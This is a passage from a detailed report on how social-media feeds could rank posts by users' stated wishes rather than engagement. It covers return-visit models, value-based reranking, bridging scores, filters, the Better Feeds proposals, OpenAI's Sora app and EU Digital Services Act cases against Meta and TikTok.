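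The evidence for these estimates is limited. Milli, Belli and Hardt mainly checked that the estimates ranked the behaviours in a sensible order. They had added the link between clicking and pressing after an earlier version gave implausible results. They recommend comparing the estimates with survey answers and watching whether more users complain or leave, but did not report either test. The estimates also depend on the assumption that users value no random notifications. If users valued a fifth of them, the same click rates in the example would imply a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.65.

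Choosing the anchor also takes judgement. Milli, Belli and Hardt decided against likes because people sometimes like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. "See less often" is clearer, but people who never press it contribute nothing to what the model learns from the anchor.

### Using the timing of return visits

A return visit alone doesn't show whether a feed was useful or just hard to resist. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues argue in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024) that the timing of return visits can help distinguish the two. In their model, a useful session gives someone a lasting reason to come back, while the pull of a tempting one fades quickly.

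The model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. A user's rate of visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

where the sum runs over all past visits t′. The rate of visits that would happen anyway is μ. The numbers of extra visits that a session directly triggers through temptation and usefulness are α₁ and α₂ on average, and they depend on how well the session's content matches the user's impulsive and considered tastes. The speeds at which the two effects fade are β₁ and β₂, with β₁ the larger.

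Suppose one session is purely tempting and another purely useful, each triggers 0.4 extra visits, and the fading rates are 4 and 1 per day, respectively.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, tempting session | Extra visits per day, useful session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 12 hours | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 day | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | Below 0.01 | 0.05 |

A platform that only counted return visits would score the two sessions equally, because each leads to 0.4 return visits. Agarwal and colleagues instead fit both curves to a user's visits, then rank posts by estimated usefulness alone. They prove that the two effects can be separated with enough data if the effects fade at different rates and some technical conditions hold. In simulations, their method reached the highest possible usefulness, while ranking by engagement reached about half that, even when temptation and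 usefulness were only slightly opposed.

The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes. One test used 1,024 batches of 1,000 visits for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that much data. Pooling data from similar users would help but make the estimates less personal. The proof also assumes that what the feed shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, whereas a real recommender learns from every visit.

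The model also leaves out long-term addiction. If someone keeps returning for weeks out of habit, regardless of what they see, a slow fade is no longer good evidence of usefulness. So return visits may be most misleading for addicted users, who most need protection.

Companies that optimise for retention face the more basic difficulty of working out which posts bring users back. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, note that returns are sparse, delayed and of uncertain connection to any particular post. Their method treats a return as a rating of the whole session and spreads the credit over the posts in it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem in choosing ranking weights. Experiments on retention have to be large and long, while in estimates from ordinary usage data, differences between users can look like effects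 of the posts.

Pinterest, an app where people save images called Pins, uses a signal that arrives sooner. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user will save a Pin and come back to it. Pinterest adds this prediction to the ranking score. Saved Pins that reappear on a user's screen the same day equal 25.8 per cent of the day's saves, but some reappear only through incidental scrolling. Deliberate clicks on saved Pins are better evidence of intent but rarer, at 4.7 per cent on the same day and 9 per cent within a week. Pinterest combines all three measures, which fits the workshop participants' experience that bookmarking and other deliberate acts are especially good signs that someone will keep using a platform.

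### Scores for quality

Platforms also give posts quality scores that are the same for every viewer. The scores may come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings, or a simple rule. Facebook, for example, has taken into account how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere on the internet.

Quality scores can differ from what users say they want, since a user may want a silly video that a rater would mark down. But workshop participants said users usually rate higher-quality posts more highly in surveys. Using quality scores in ranking can also distort comparisons between feeds. When Facebook and Instagram moved users to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of untrustworthy posts rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. The ordinary feeds used quality scores as well as predicted engagement, so this doesn't show that engagement ranking by itself favours trustworthy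 sources.

### Letting users choose the values

Language models have made it practical to score posts for much more specific qualities. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds in real time by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses the 19 values of Schwartz's scale. GPT-4o gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for each value, and the user sets a weight from −1 to 1 for each. The post's total is the dot product of the two:

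S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A post about helping a sick neighbour that scores 5 for caring totals 5. A colleague's modest announcement of a promotion, which scores 5 for achievement and 1 for caring, totals 3.5. A boastful announcement, which scores 6 for achievement and 4 for power, totals −1.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In the first study, 141 X users each saw four pairs of feeds made from their own "For You" posts. One feed kept X's order, and the other ranked the posts by a value the participant held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The rate ranged from 100 per cent when the value was preserving nature to 47.1 per cent when it was avoiding upsetting other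 people.

In a second study, 250 participants set the weights themselves with sliders. Changing several values at once made the feed harder to recognise, although this effect eventually levelled off. The order of the posts also had very little in common with X's. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds. If there are no ties, that means the two rankings agreed on about 53 per cent of pairs of posts.

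These tests show that users' choices have a visible effect, but not that people would prefer the feeds after a month. The system re-ranks only posts that X's algorithm has already selected, so it can't show a caring post that X never retrieved.

The labels are another weak point. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people rated the values expressed in 5,211 posts, and they often disagreed. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed equality, but they were divided on whether it expressed humility. Ratings from a language model without special training matched individuals' ratings even less closely than those matched each other. But in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, GPT-4o's scores were slightly closer to the average rating than a typical person's were. Both results can be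 true, because a model's scores can be close to the average without putting posts in the order any particular person would.

Epstein and colleagues improved the predictions by asking each user to label a few posts first. People's agreement with the personalised model was 66 per cent higher than their agreement with other people. Without this step, a user who moves the humility slider may get posts that fit someone else's idea of humility.

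### Keeping a feed in line with a user's wishes

Sliders work only if people remember to adjust them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks users about their preferences while they scroll. Users describe what they want to "See More" of or "Avoid", and the extension lists the kinds of video each preference covers. When it is unclear whether a video matches, the extension asks the user and updates the list. If someone dislikes a game clip after watching several, the extension may suggest an "Avoid" preference for game videos.

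If fewer than 6 per cent of the videos in a user's feed over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass searches for matching videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them. YouTube's recommender treats this as the user's own engagement. If that isn't enough, Compass inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them.

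Fifteen people took part in a ten-day trial, each in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a version without the questions and automatic corrections, and had to press a button to realign their feeds.

| | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |

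Users of the manual version pressed the realignment button fewer than two times on average, and one forgot the system existed. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds and found the system just as easy to use. The two versions did not differ significantly on "Avoid" preferences, but this is weak evidence about whether removal works, because the manual version also filtered out unwanted videos.

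The trial was small. Barua and colleagues recruited participants, mostly aged 18 to 24, through personal contacts and assigned them to the two versions alternately rather than at random. The differences in "See More" videos are large enough to be promising, though Compass had inserted some of those videos itself. Compass could get YouTube to act on a stated preference only by faking the engagement that the recommender rewards.

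### Larger experiments on live feeds

Browser extensions also let researchers test new rankings without a platform's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes how the extension captures incoming posts, a model rescores them, and the browser displays them in the new order. But researchers usually can't see the full pool of candidate posts, so they can't measure what a platform could achieve by changing its ranking from the start.

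*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used this method to raise or lower X users' exposure to posts expressing partisan animosity, and surveyed them within the feed. It reports that the change affected how they felt about the other political side.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended the approach to Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. Expert judges chose five new ranking algorithms from a competition, and researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these or to the platform's usual ranking. The new algorithms used language models to find "prosocial" posts and comments, then moved them up the feed or added more of them. According to the study's subtitle, this reduced polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement".

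If that result holds up, it weakens the argument that platforms can't afford a less divisive feed. However, the sample includes only people who kept the extension for at least a week. If a new ranking led dissatisfied users to remove the extension sooner, its effect on engagement would look better than it was. The researchers and competitors also decided what counted as prosocial, so the experiment tests a social goal rather than users' stated wishes.

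### Whether the new targets become bad proxies too

Survey answers and return visits are also proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them. Ranking posts by predicted survey answers favours those whose scores the model overestimates. Creators may learn which features raise those predictions, such as a solemn tone or a closing lesson, and add them without making their videos more worthwhile. A platform could improve its survey results without changing the feed by asking people only about posts they had already liked, and it can raise return visits by sending more notifications.

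One practical advantage of surveys is that a platform can keep some random answers out of training and use them to check the model. If the average predicted share of favourable answers rises from 60 to 70 per cent but the actual share rises only from 60 to 62, the platform can tell that the feed is favouring posts the model overrates. The same check on predicted clicks would only confirm that people click, not that they value what they click on. But the survey check can't detect a badly chosen question, or tastes that the feed has changed. To detect those problems, a platform would need different questions, including some about whole sessions, and comparisons over months.

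### Approval across divides

Even when users accurately report what they want, ranking by their answers can produce a one-sided feed, as it did when researchers ranked tweets this way. *Bridging-based ranking* addresses this by favouring posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

One simple bridging score is the geometric mean of the approval rates in two groups. If 90 per cent of left-leaning readers and 10 per cent of right-leaning readers approve of an attack on the right, the attack scores 30 per cent. A civil post approved by 50 per cent of left-leaning readers and 45 per cent of right-leaning readers scores about 47 per cent, so it ranks higher.

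| | Average approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the right | 0.50 | √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.30 |
| Civil post | 0.475 | √(0.50 × 0.45) = 0.47 |

The average puts the attack first, while the bridging score puts the civil post first. The bridging score has to use approval rather than engagement, because engagement includes angry replies from the other side.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook study in which comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality. Twitter's Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, favours notes supported by people who otherwise disagree. In 2022, Twitter researchers found that such notes did better on helpfulness and on correcting false information. These results concern comments and notes, so they don't show that people would enjoy a whole feed ranked this way.

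According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the non-profit platform Sparkable gives visibility to posts rated highly by users who have disagreed on other topics. The video platform Dailymotion instead adds videos that cover subjects a user enjoys but express a strong or opposing opinion. This increases variety, but the opposing video could be an attack that only the other side likes.

Bridging also has drawbacks. A post about discrimination may matter greatly to a minority and get little approval from everyone else, so a strict bridging score would bury it. The platform has to decide which divide to bridge, and people can try to cheat by posing as members of the other side.

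Bridging can also conflict with an individual's stated preference. Suppose a left-leaning reader has an 80 per cent chance of wanting the attack and a 60 per cent chance of wanting the civil post. If the platform adds the reader's predicted answer to the bridging score, the attack stays ahead, 1.10 to 1.07. If it counts the bridging score twice, the civil post leads, 1.55 to 1.40. The second ranking is less hostile, but its top post is the one this reader is less likely to want.

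## Design rules that stop engagement from outweighing user protection

Even when a platform changes what its ranking score rewards, other terms in the score can still outweigh a user's stated wish. A platform can prevent this by applying some wishes as rules outside the score. Researchers have also proposed rules for how long companies should honor those wishes, how they should judge new features and who should check the results.

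### Weights and constraints

Unlike a weight, a *constraint* is a condition that a post must meet before its score matters at all. Let e be a post's score before the user's instruction counts, and let h be 1 if the user has excluded the post's topic and 0 if not. The platform can then either

- rank all posts by e − λh, where λ is the size of the penalty, or
- rank by e alone, using only posts with h = 0.

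Under X's 2023 weights, the invented Post A (a stranger's provocation) scored 0.635 and Post B (a friend's holiday photo) scored 0.161. If Post A is about politics and the user has excluded politics, the penalty must exceed 0.474 to put Post B first. A penalty of 0.5 is enough for Post A, but not for an otherwise identical Post C that the user has a 20 per cent chance of replying to, instead of 10. Post C scores 1.985, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.824.

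| Treatment of the excluded topic | Post A | Post C | Post B (not excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.635 | 1.985 | 0.161 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.135 | 1.485 | 0.161 |
| Score multiplied by 0.2 | 0.127 | 0.397 | 0.161 |
| Filter | Removed | Removed | 0.161 |

Both the penalty and the multiplier work on Post A and fail on Post C. They protect the user least from the most engaging posts on the excluded topic, which may be the posts that led the user to exclude it.

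If scores have an upper limit, a huge penalty has almost the same effect as a filter. But engineers would have to check the penalty's size whenever they changed another weight, and a penalized post could still appear once the user had scrolled past everything else. X already uses filters for blocked accounts and muted words.

### What a filter costs

Unlike a filter for blocked accounts, a topic filter depends on a model that can misclassify posts. Suppose 85 of 1,700 candidate posts are about politics. A model that misses a quarter of them, as Meta's did in the test by Xu and colleagues, removes 64 and leaves 21 with their full scores. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other posts, it removes 32 that the user never objected to, a third of all the posts it removes. These errors are a reason to remove only clear matches and lower the scores of doubtful ones.

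A strict filter can also leave too few posts to choose from. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, analyse this cost for leisure outings, where a bad recommendation wastes a trip. Their recommender suggests a place only if its estimated benefit to the user passes a threshold θ. If no place passes, it suggests nothing and the user chooses unaided. Average welfare is

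U(θ) = p(θ)μ(θ) + (1 − p(θ))U₀

where p is the chance that at least one place passes, μ is the average welfare from the place it then recommends, and U₀ is the average welfare from an unaided choice. These invented values, with U₀ = 1, show the trade-off:

| Filter | p | μ | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Moderate | 0.9 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Severe | 0.3 | 4 | 1.9 |

Uğurel and Yabe prove that welfare is highest at an intermediate filter strictness, θ. As θ rises, welfare changes at the rate pμ′ + (μ − U₀)p′, where a prime marks a rate of change. The first term is the gain from better recommendations, and the second is the loss from making fewer of them. When the filter is very loose, tightening it slightly almost never removes every option, so the gain exceeds the loss. When it is very strict, hardly any recommendations remain, and welfare falls towards U₀, the welfare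 from unaided choices. The proof assumes that unfiltered recommendations are better than unaided choices on average and that errors in estimating benefit follow a normal distribution.

They also simulated 250 travellers over 60 days. Without a filter, the average outing had a net benefit of 0.089. Requiring a 30 per cent chance that an outing would be worth the trip raised this to 0.214, and requiring 60 per cent raised it to 0.231. At 90 per cent the system made no recommendations at all. Net benefit peaked at both 30 and 60 per cent, although the proof allows only one peak. Results varied between simulation runs by more than the difference between the peaks, so one of them may be noise.

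In a social feed, unlike in this model, an unwanted post usually wastes seconds of the user's time rather than an evening. The threshold also applies to the system's own guess about what is good for someone, while a user who has excluded a topic has already decided that. The result is therefore more relevant to how certain a classifier should be that a post is about politics before removing it, and doesn't justify following an exclusion only partly. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might accept many wrongly removed posts to avoid one diet video, but a news reader might not, so users could reasonably set this strictness themselves.

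### Instructions before inferences

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Better Feeds* that platforms must let users choose which kinds of posts they want recommended or blocked, and must honour those choices. The Knight-Georgetown Institute convened this group of 16 experts, which includes Narayanan. They regard settings and controls as the best evidence of what users value over the long term. If a user hasn't set any, platforms can look at the accounts they follow, and predictions based on other people's surveys are a reasonable fallback. The experts don't accept short-term engagement alone as evidence of what users value, however well it predicts clicks.

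*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that users instruct the ranking system directly in ordinary language, so that feeds reflect their conscious goals as well as their habits.

The main difficulty is that users' instructions are vague. Someone who asks for fewer diet videos may or may not want advice on what to eat before a marathon, and what they watch might help a platform work out which. A platform that gives instructions precedence can still use this behaviour, as long as it does so to interpret the request and not to override it.

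A user's instructions can also conflict. A user might follow a local newspaper but ask for fewer disaster videos, and then the newspaper covers a flood. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) suggests treating source, subject and style of coverage as separate choices. A limit on recommended disaster videos would not affect search results or posts from followed accounts unless the user asked for that. Trattner also wants platforms to show users how they have interpreted a request, so that users can correct any misreading.

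### How long an instruction lasts

Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps bringing the illness back. If the reader then asks it to stop, the request needs a stated scope and duration, because people can mean quite different things by it. His distinctions could work like this in a ranking system:

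| Request | Effect on the feed | Effect of later viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Show less of this | Lower scores | Can gradually change the scores |
| Pause this for a month | Filter until a set date | None before that date |
| Exclude this until further notice | Filter | None until the user lifts it |

A pause or exclusion would end early only if the user deliberately changed it, and reading one related article wouldn't count as a deliberate change. This would prevent the relapses that Kaplan and colleagues found on TikTok.

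The model can keep learning from what someone watches even while the feed is filtered. If someone watches 20 disaster videos through search during a month-long pause, the model may predict even more interest in them when the pause ends. Trattner says people can reasonably ask a system to stop rebuilding an interest they have rejected. To meet that request, a platform would also have to limit what the model learns from such viewing.

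One objection is that people change their minds. Someone who excludes running videos after an injury may be training again a year later and have forgotten the exclusion. A list of active instructions and an expiry date chosen by the user would both help.

A platform could also ask users whether they want to lift an exclusion, preferably on a date fixed in advance. A question that appears just after someone has watched a betting clip comes when the temptation is strongest, and a company that gains from a "yes" has an incentive to keep asking. A scheduled reminder would avoid both problems, especially if the exclusion stayed in force when the user didn't respond. Wrongly keeping an exclusion is also often less harmful than wrongly lifting it, because a runner can still find running videos through search, whereas someone trying to stop gambling can't unsee a betting clip.

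### Defaults for people who never open the settings

Most users never give the platform an instruction, so rules that cover only instructions would leave their feeds unchanged. Moehring and colleagues write that defaults will always affect users' experience more than optional settings do. They want platforms to optimise minors' feeds by default for long-term value, which they define as serving people's considered, forward-looking preferences. Under their proposal, a platform that doesn't know enough about what minors value would have to give them a non-personalised feed. Outside the United States, where they see fewer legal obstacles, they recommend a default based on long-term value for everyone.

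The fallback could be worse than the feed it replaces. Moehring and colleagues say chronological feeds reward spam-like posting. They also warn that when platforms have to offer a poor alternative, users may switch back to engagement ranking, and companies can then claim that people prefer it. They expect the fallback to push platforms into learning what minors value, because personalisation is worth so much to the platforms, but teenagers would have the worse feed in the meantime.

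A protective default for adults requires someone to decide what they value. Moehring and colleagues let each platform choose how to determine this, which allows for differences between, say, a video app and a neighbourhood forum. But it also lets a company choose a definition of long-term value that its feed already meets. To address this, they would require evidence from what users have expressly said they want, and they suggest that outside surveys of users' regret could check the company's claims.

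### Judging a year's changes together

A two-week launch test can miss slow benefits and slow harms. *Better Feeds* proposes that every platform always have a comparison running that lasts at least 12 months. Each year, a new group of users would keep the current version of the product while everyone else received that year's changes. The platform would compare how many people in each group were still active after one, six and 12 months, how satisfied they were, and how they fared on measures such as well-being and conflict. It would publish the aggregate results, and an independent auditor would check the experiment every year.

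Changes meant only to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as a fix that reduces content about self-harm, could go to both groups. Otherwise, the experiment would deliberately withhold protection from some users.

A company could still game the comparison by neglecting the group that keeps the old product. If engineers stopped retraining that group's ranking models, its feed would get worse and the new features would look better than they are. Moehring and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine both versions of the ranking system and check that the comparison group resembles the wider user base.

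Even a properly run annual experiment measures only the combined effect of the year's changes. If one change raises satisfaction by 0.03 standard deviations and another lowers it by 0.02, the experiment would show a total gain of 0.01 and miss the harmful change. Even that total would be hard to detect, because measuring such small shifts requires so many survey answers. Annual comparisons can therefore supplement tests of single changes but not replace them.

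Jonathan Stray, another member of the *Better Feeds* group, says in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Tech Policy Press) that ranking by engagement improves long-term retention. If he is right, a year-long test scored only on retention would often favour engagement ranking. The longer test can protect users whose return visits are partly habit only if surveys and measures of harm also count in the launch decision.

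Money is another obstacle. Cheng and colleagues argue that a change that cuts advertising views too much is unlikely to last, whatever its other merits. Publishing the results of such a change would at least let outsiders see what users lost when a company reversed it.

### Keeping the measurement of harm independent

Many technology companies give each team an objective and a few numerical targets, and may tie pay and recognition to them. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the targets for the teams that design feeds. If a team's targets consistently covered engagement and never user value, satisfaction or harm, they would treat that as a warning sign. Because a company could easily publish one set of targets and use another internally, they recommend auditing the targets too.

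The same conflict of interest is a reason to separate the people who measure harm from those responsible for growth. If an analyst's manager is paid to increase sessions, a finding that the latest increase made users miserable hurts them both. The analyst may choose a survey question less likely to reveal harm, or the manager may withhold the result. A separate reporting line and budget would weaken that pressure, and would also have made it harder for Instagram employees to limit the safety data that reached Mosseri.

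Separating analysts from the product team also has drawbacks. They may hear about a change too late to measure it properly, or not know the product well enough to ask the right question. They also need someone with the authority to act on what they find. At Facebook, Zuckerberg would not extend the fix for reshares broadly, despite good test results.

Regulators can collect some evidence without the company's help. Moehring and colleagues point to the United Kingdom and Australia, where regulators already survey people about their experiences online. Regulators can use such surveys to compare platforms on the same questions, but not to identify which ranking change caused a difference.

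### Letting outsiders test the controls

When Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons, YouTube replied that they were never meant to suppress whole topics. Such disputes would be easier to settle if platforms stated what each control covers and for how long, because outsiders could then check whether it does what was promised. Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline, and whether people understand what replaces it.

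For example, researchers could set up 200 accounts with the same history and pause politics on all of them for 30 days. They would then use half the accounts to read one political article found through search. If a few political posts appeared equally often in both groups, the filter was probably misclassifying them. If they appeared mainly on the accounts used to read the article, the platform was letting behaviour override the pause. To test "show less", the researchers would also need a third group of accounts that never made the request.

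Published code and weights would help explain a failure. *Better Feeds* recommends disclosing all the data that goes into ranking, but only the quartile of each weight, since companies may claim the exact numbers as trade secrets. A quartile could show that replies count heavily, but not whether they outweigh objections, and that comparison decided the order of Posts A and B. The feed itself would therefore still need testing.

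### OpenAI's principles for Sora

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. In *Sora 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, acknowledged how addictive such a service could become. He said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for having used Sora. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the app.

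OpenAI set a target for Sora's long-run value and attached a consequence to missing it, which goes further than most companies' promises. But the result would depend on whom OpenAI asked. Suppose 100 people try the app and 50 leave because they dislike it. If 30 of the remaining 50 say it improved their lives, the app passes with 60 per cent of current users, but those 30 are only 30 per cent of everyone who tried it. Users would also have to imagine six months without Sora, whereas a comparison group would actually go without it. Altman said OpenAI would periodically check Sora's effects on mood and well-being, but his post did not provide for anyone outside the company to do so.

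OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) described a feed meant to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling. People could tell the algorithm what they were in the mood for, and parents could turn off personalisation and control continuous scrolling for teenagers.

The same document lists the data OpenAI might use for ranking and puts instructions to "see less content like this" under "content engagement signals", along with views, likes, comments and remixes. The document doesn't say whether such an instruction would outrank the other signals or how long it would last. The protections for teenagers also depended on parents changing a setting. Rewarding participation could have made a difference, but a remix is still engagement. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app* noted that the design relied on short videos and quick feedback loops.

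OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, just as the first users were reaching six months on the app, and took it offline on 26 April. Altman said OpenAI needed its computing power for other products, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. New downloads had also fallen by 32 per cent between November and December, according to figures in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026).

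Some reports give user protection a larger role in Sora's closure. Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, writes that OpenAI closed Sora to avoid adding the addictive features that would have made it profitable, but doesn't quote Altman saying so. Business Today's *"I felt terrible…," said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* reports a narrower claim from the same interview, that OpenAI decided against moving Sora into ChatGPT partly because it could encourage addictive behaviour. That concern may well have influenced what OpenAI did with the technology afterwards. None of these accounts cites an answer to the six-month question, so Sora's closure is not evidence that the test worked.

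### Paternalism

Altman's launch post also said that if users "truly just want to doom scroll and be angry", Sora would help them do it. He didn't want the company to be paternalistic about what counts as time well spent.

Paternalism means overriding people's wishes for their own good, so enforcing an exclusion that the user chose is not paternalistic. A platform that drops the exclusion after a few late-night views is judging on the user's behalf that the views show what they really want.

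Altman's own experience shows how wrong that judgement can be. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026), he studied TikTok while OpenAI was building Sora. He started with ten minutes before bed and ended up watching for three hours on a Saturday afternoon. He said he was enjoying it "like a drug", then deleted the app. Until then, his viewing would have looked to TikTok like growing satisfaction.

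The harder case is a user who deliberately tries to lift their own exclusion at midnight. Allowing this with a single tap offers little protection against impulse, but a week's delay may block a sincere change of mind. One compromise is to let people choose a delay of up to a day when they set the exclusion. The platform would then enforce the user's own terms, and nobody would be stuck with an old decision for long.

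Protective defaults are more paternalistic than opt-in protections because they apply to people who haven't asked for them. The case for them is stronger for children than for adults, and they impose less on people if they are easy to turn off. But engagement ranking is usually a default too, so platforms that keep it are also choosing for people who never open the settings.

If an adult reads the options and asks for a feed of furious political arguments, a platform that gives users' instructions precedence should provide it. This rule can't protect users from their own requests, and it does nothing for the people targeted by the posts that such a feed rewards.

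## What the law requires of feeds

A company can adopt protective design rules and later drop them unless a law requires them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022 and fully in force since February 2024, contains several rules for feeds. The strictest apply only to "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

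### The Digital Services Act, article by article

**Article 25** forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are known as *dark patterns*. One example would be making users confirm in a pop-up every day that they really want to keep a chronological feed.

The article doesn't apply to practices already covered by the EU's data-protection law or its directive on unfair commercial practices. It also applies only to interfaces, and a ranking score isn't obviously part of one. If a feed shows a post because predicted replies outweigh a predicted objection, nothing on the screen has misled the user. A "not interested" button with almost no effect is easier to challenge, because the system doesn't do what the label says.

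**Article 27** requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. It doesn't require platforms to publish the weights, so a reader may still not know whether predicted replies outweigh predicted objections. Nor does it require platforms to offer more than one way of ranking, but those that do must let users switch directly and easily from where the ranked posts appear.

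**Article 38** requires very large platforms to give each of their recommender systems at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. When a user chooses this option, predictions about them no longer outweigh their wishes in the feed, and their later viewing no longer cancels those wishes.

A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement, for example by showing everyone the posts with the most comments nationwide. It may also be unable to use much of what a user has asked for, since ranking by a declared interest in gardening could itself count as profiling. Article 38 therefore helps people who want to leave the personalised feed, but not those who want one that follows their instructions.

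**Articles 34 and 35** require very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These include serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to the risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

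These two articles can apply to the weights in a ranking score and to a company's decision to remove a control, so in principle they cover all three kinds of override. But they protect against harm, not against a feed ignoring what users ask for. Showing celebrity gossip to someone who asked for gardening is hardly a systemic risk. The company also writes the first assessment of its own risks.

The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025 under **Article 28**, address the problem more directly. They recommend that platforms prioritise explicit signals over implicit ones when recommending posts to minors, and that feedback such as "show me less" have a lasting effect. The first recommendation addresses cases where other terms in the ranking score outweigh a user's stated wish, and the second addresses cases where later behaviour cancels it. The guidelines are not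 binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with Article 28. They also do not specify how strong a lasting effect must be. For example, X's 2023 penalty on an author lasted for months but could stop making a difference within days.

### Whether a choice of feed must last

Facebook and Instagram already had a chronological option when the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in 2025. But users who switched to it got the profiled feed back when they reopened the app or, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*, when they moved around the platform.

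On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option easy to reach for each type of content (the homepage, reels and comments) and to keep the user's selection in place until the user changed it (DLA Piper, 2025). The court found that Meta had breached Article 27, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Kienhuis Legal's *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta* reports that the court also held automatically reverting the user's choice to be a dark pattern under Article 25. With a general election due on 29 October, the court added that the practice infringed users' freedom of information (TRT World's *Dutch court orders Meta to let users opt out of algorithmic timelines*).

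Meta appealed, and the appeal court gave it until the end of December to comply. Shortly before the hearing in January 2026, Meta withdrew much of its appeal. El Especialito's *Meta acepta cronologías sin algoritmos en Países Bajos* reports Bits of Freedom's claim that, by doing so, Meta accepted that it had broken the law. The judgment, Court of Appeal Amsterdam's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), states only that Meta withdrew some of its grounds for appeal.

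The appeal court upheld the ruling on 10 March. According to Security.NL's *Meta verliest hoger beroep in zaak over profilerende tijdlijn Facebook en Instagram*, the court found that Meta had made most but not all of the required changes. It raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million because the lower sum had not been enough of an incentive. Meta said it was confident that it complied with the DSA and would contest the case in full proceedings (CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). The orders are therefore provisional and cover only users in the Netherlands.

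Someone also had to check whether Meta was carrying out the court's orders. Bits of Freedom writes in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that, to find out, it had used Meta's platforms more in the preceding months than ever before.

Automatic reversion is a product decision that clearly discards a stated preference, and the ruling stops it. It is less certain that the same reasoning protects a "not interested" press. In both cases the platform later undoes the user's choice without asking. But choosing a chronological feed is an unambiguous instruction about the whole feed, while a press on one video is not. Article 27 also protects the choice between ways of ranking, and a court might not treat every piece of feedback as such a choice. A user who had set a clearly labelled control, such as "exclude this topic until further notice", would have a stronger case.

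### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and published preliminary findings two years later. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode" and lead to compulsive use. This description resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two selves.

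Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, notes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. She argues that the term should refer to a whole service, in which the interface keeps people scrolling while the recommender learns what keeps each person's attention. On that view, removing autoplay but leaving the ranking alone would fix only part of the problem.

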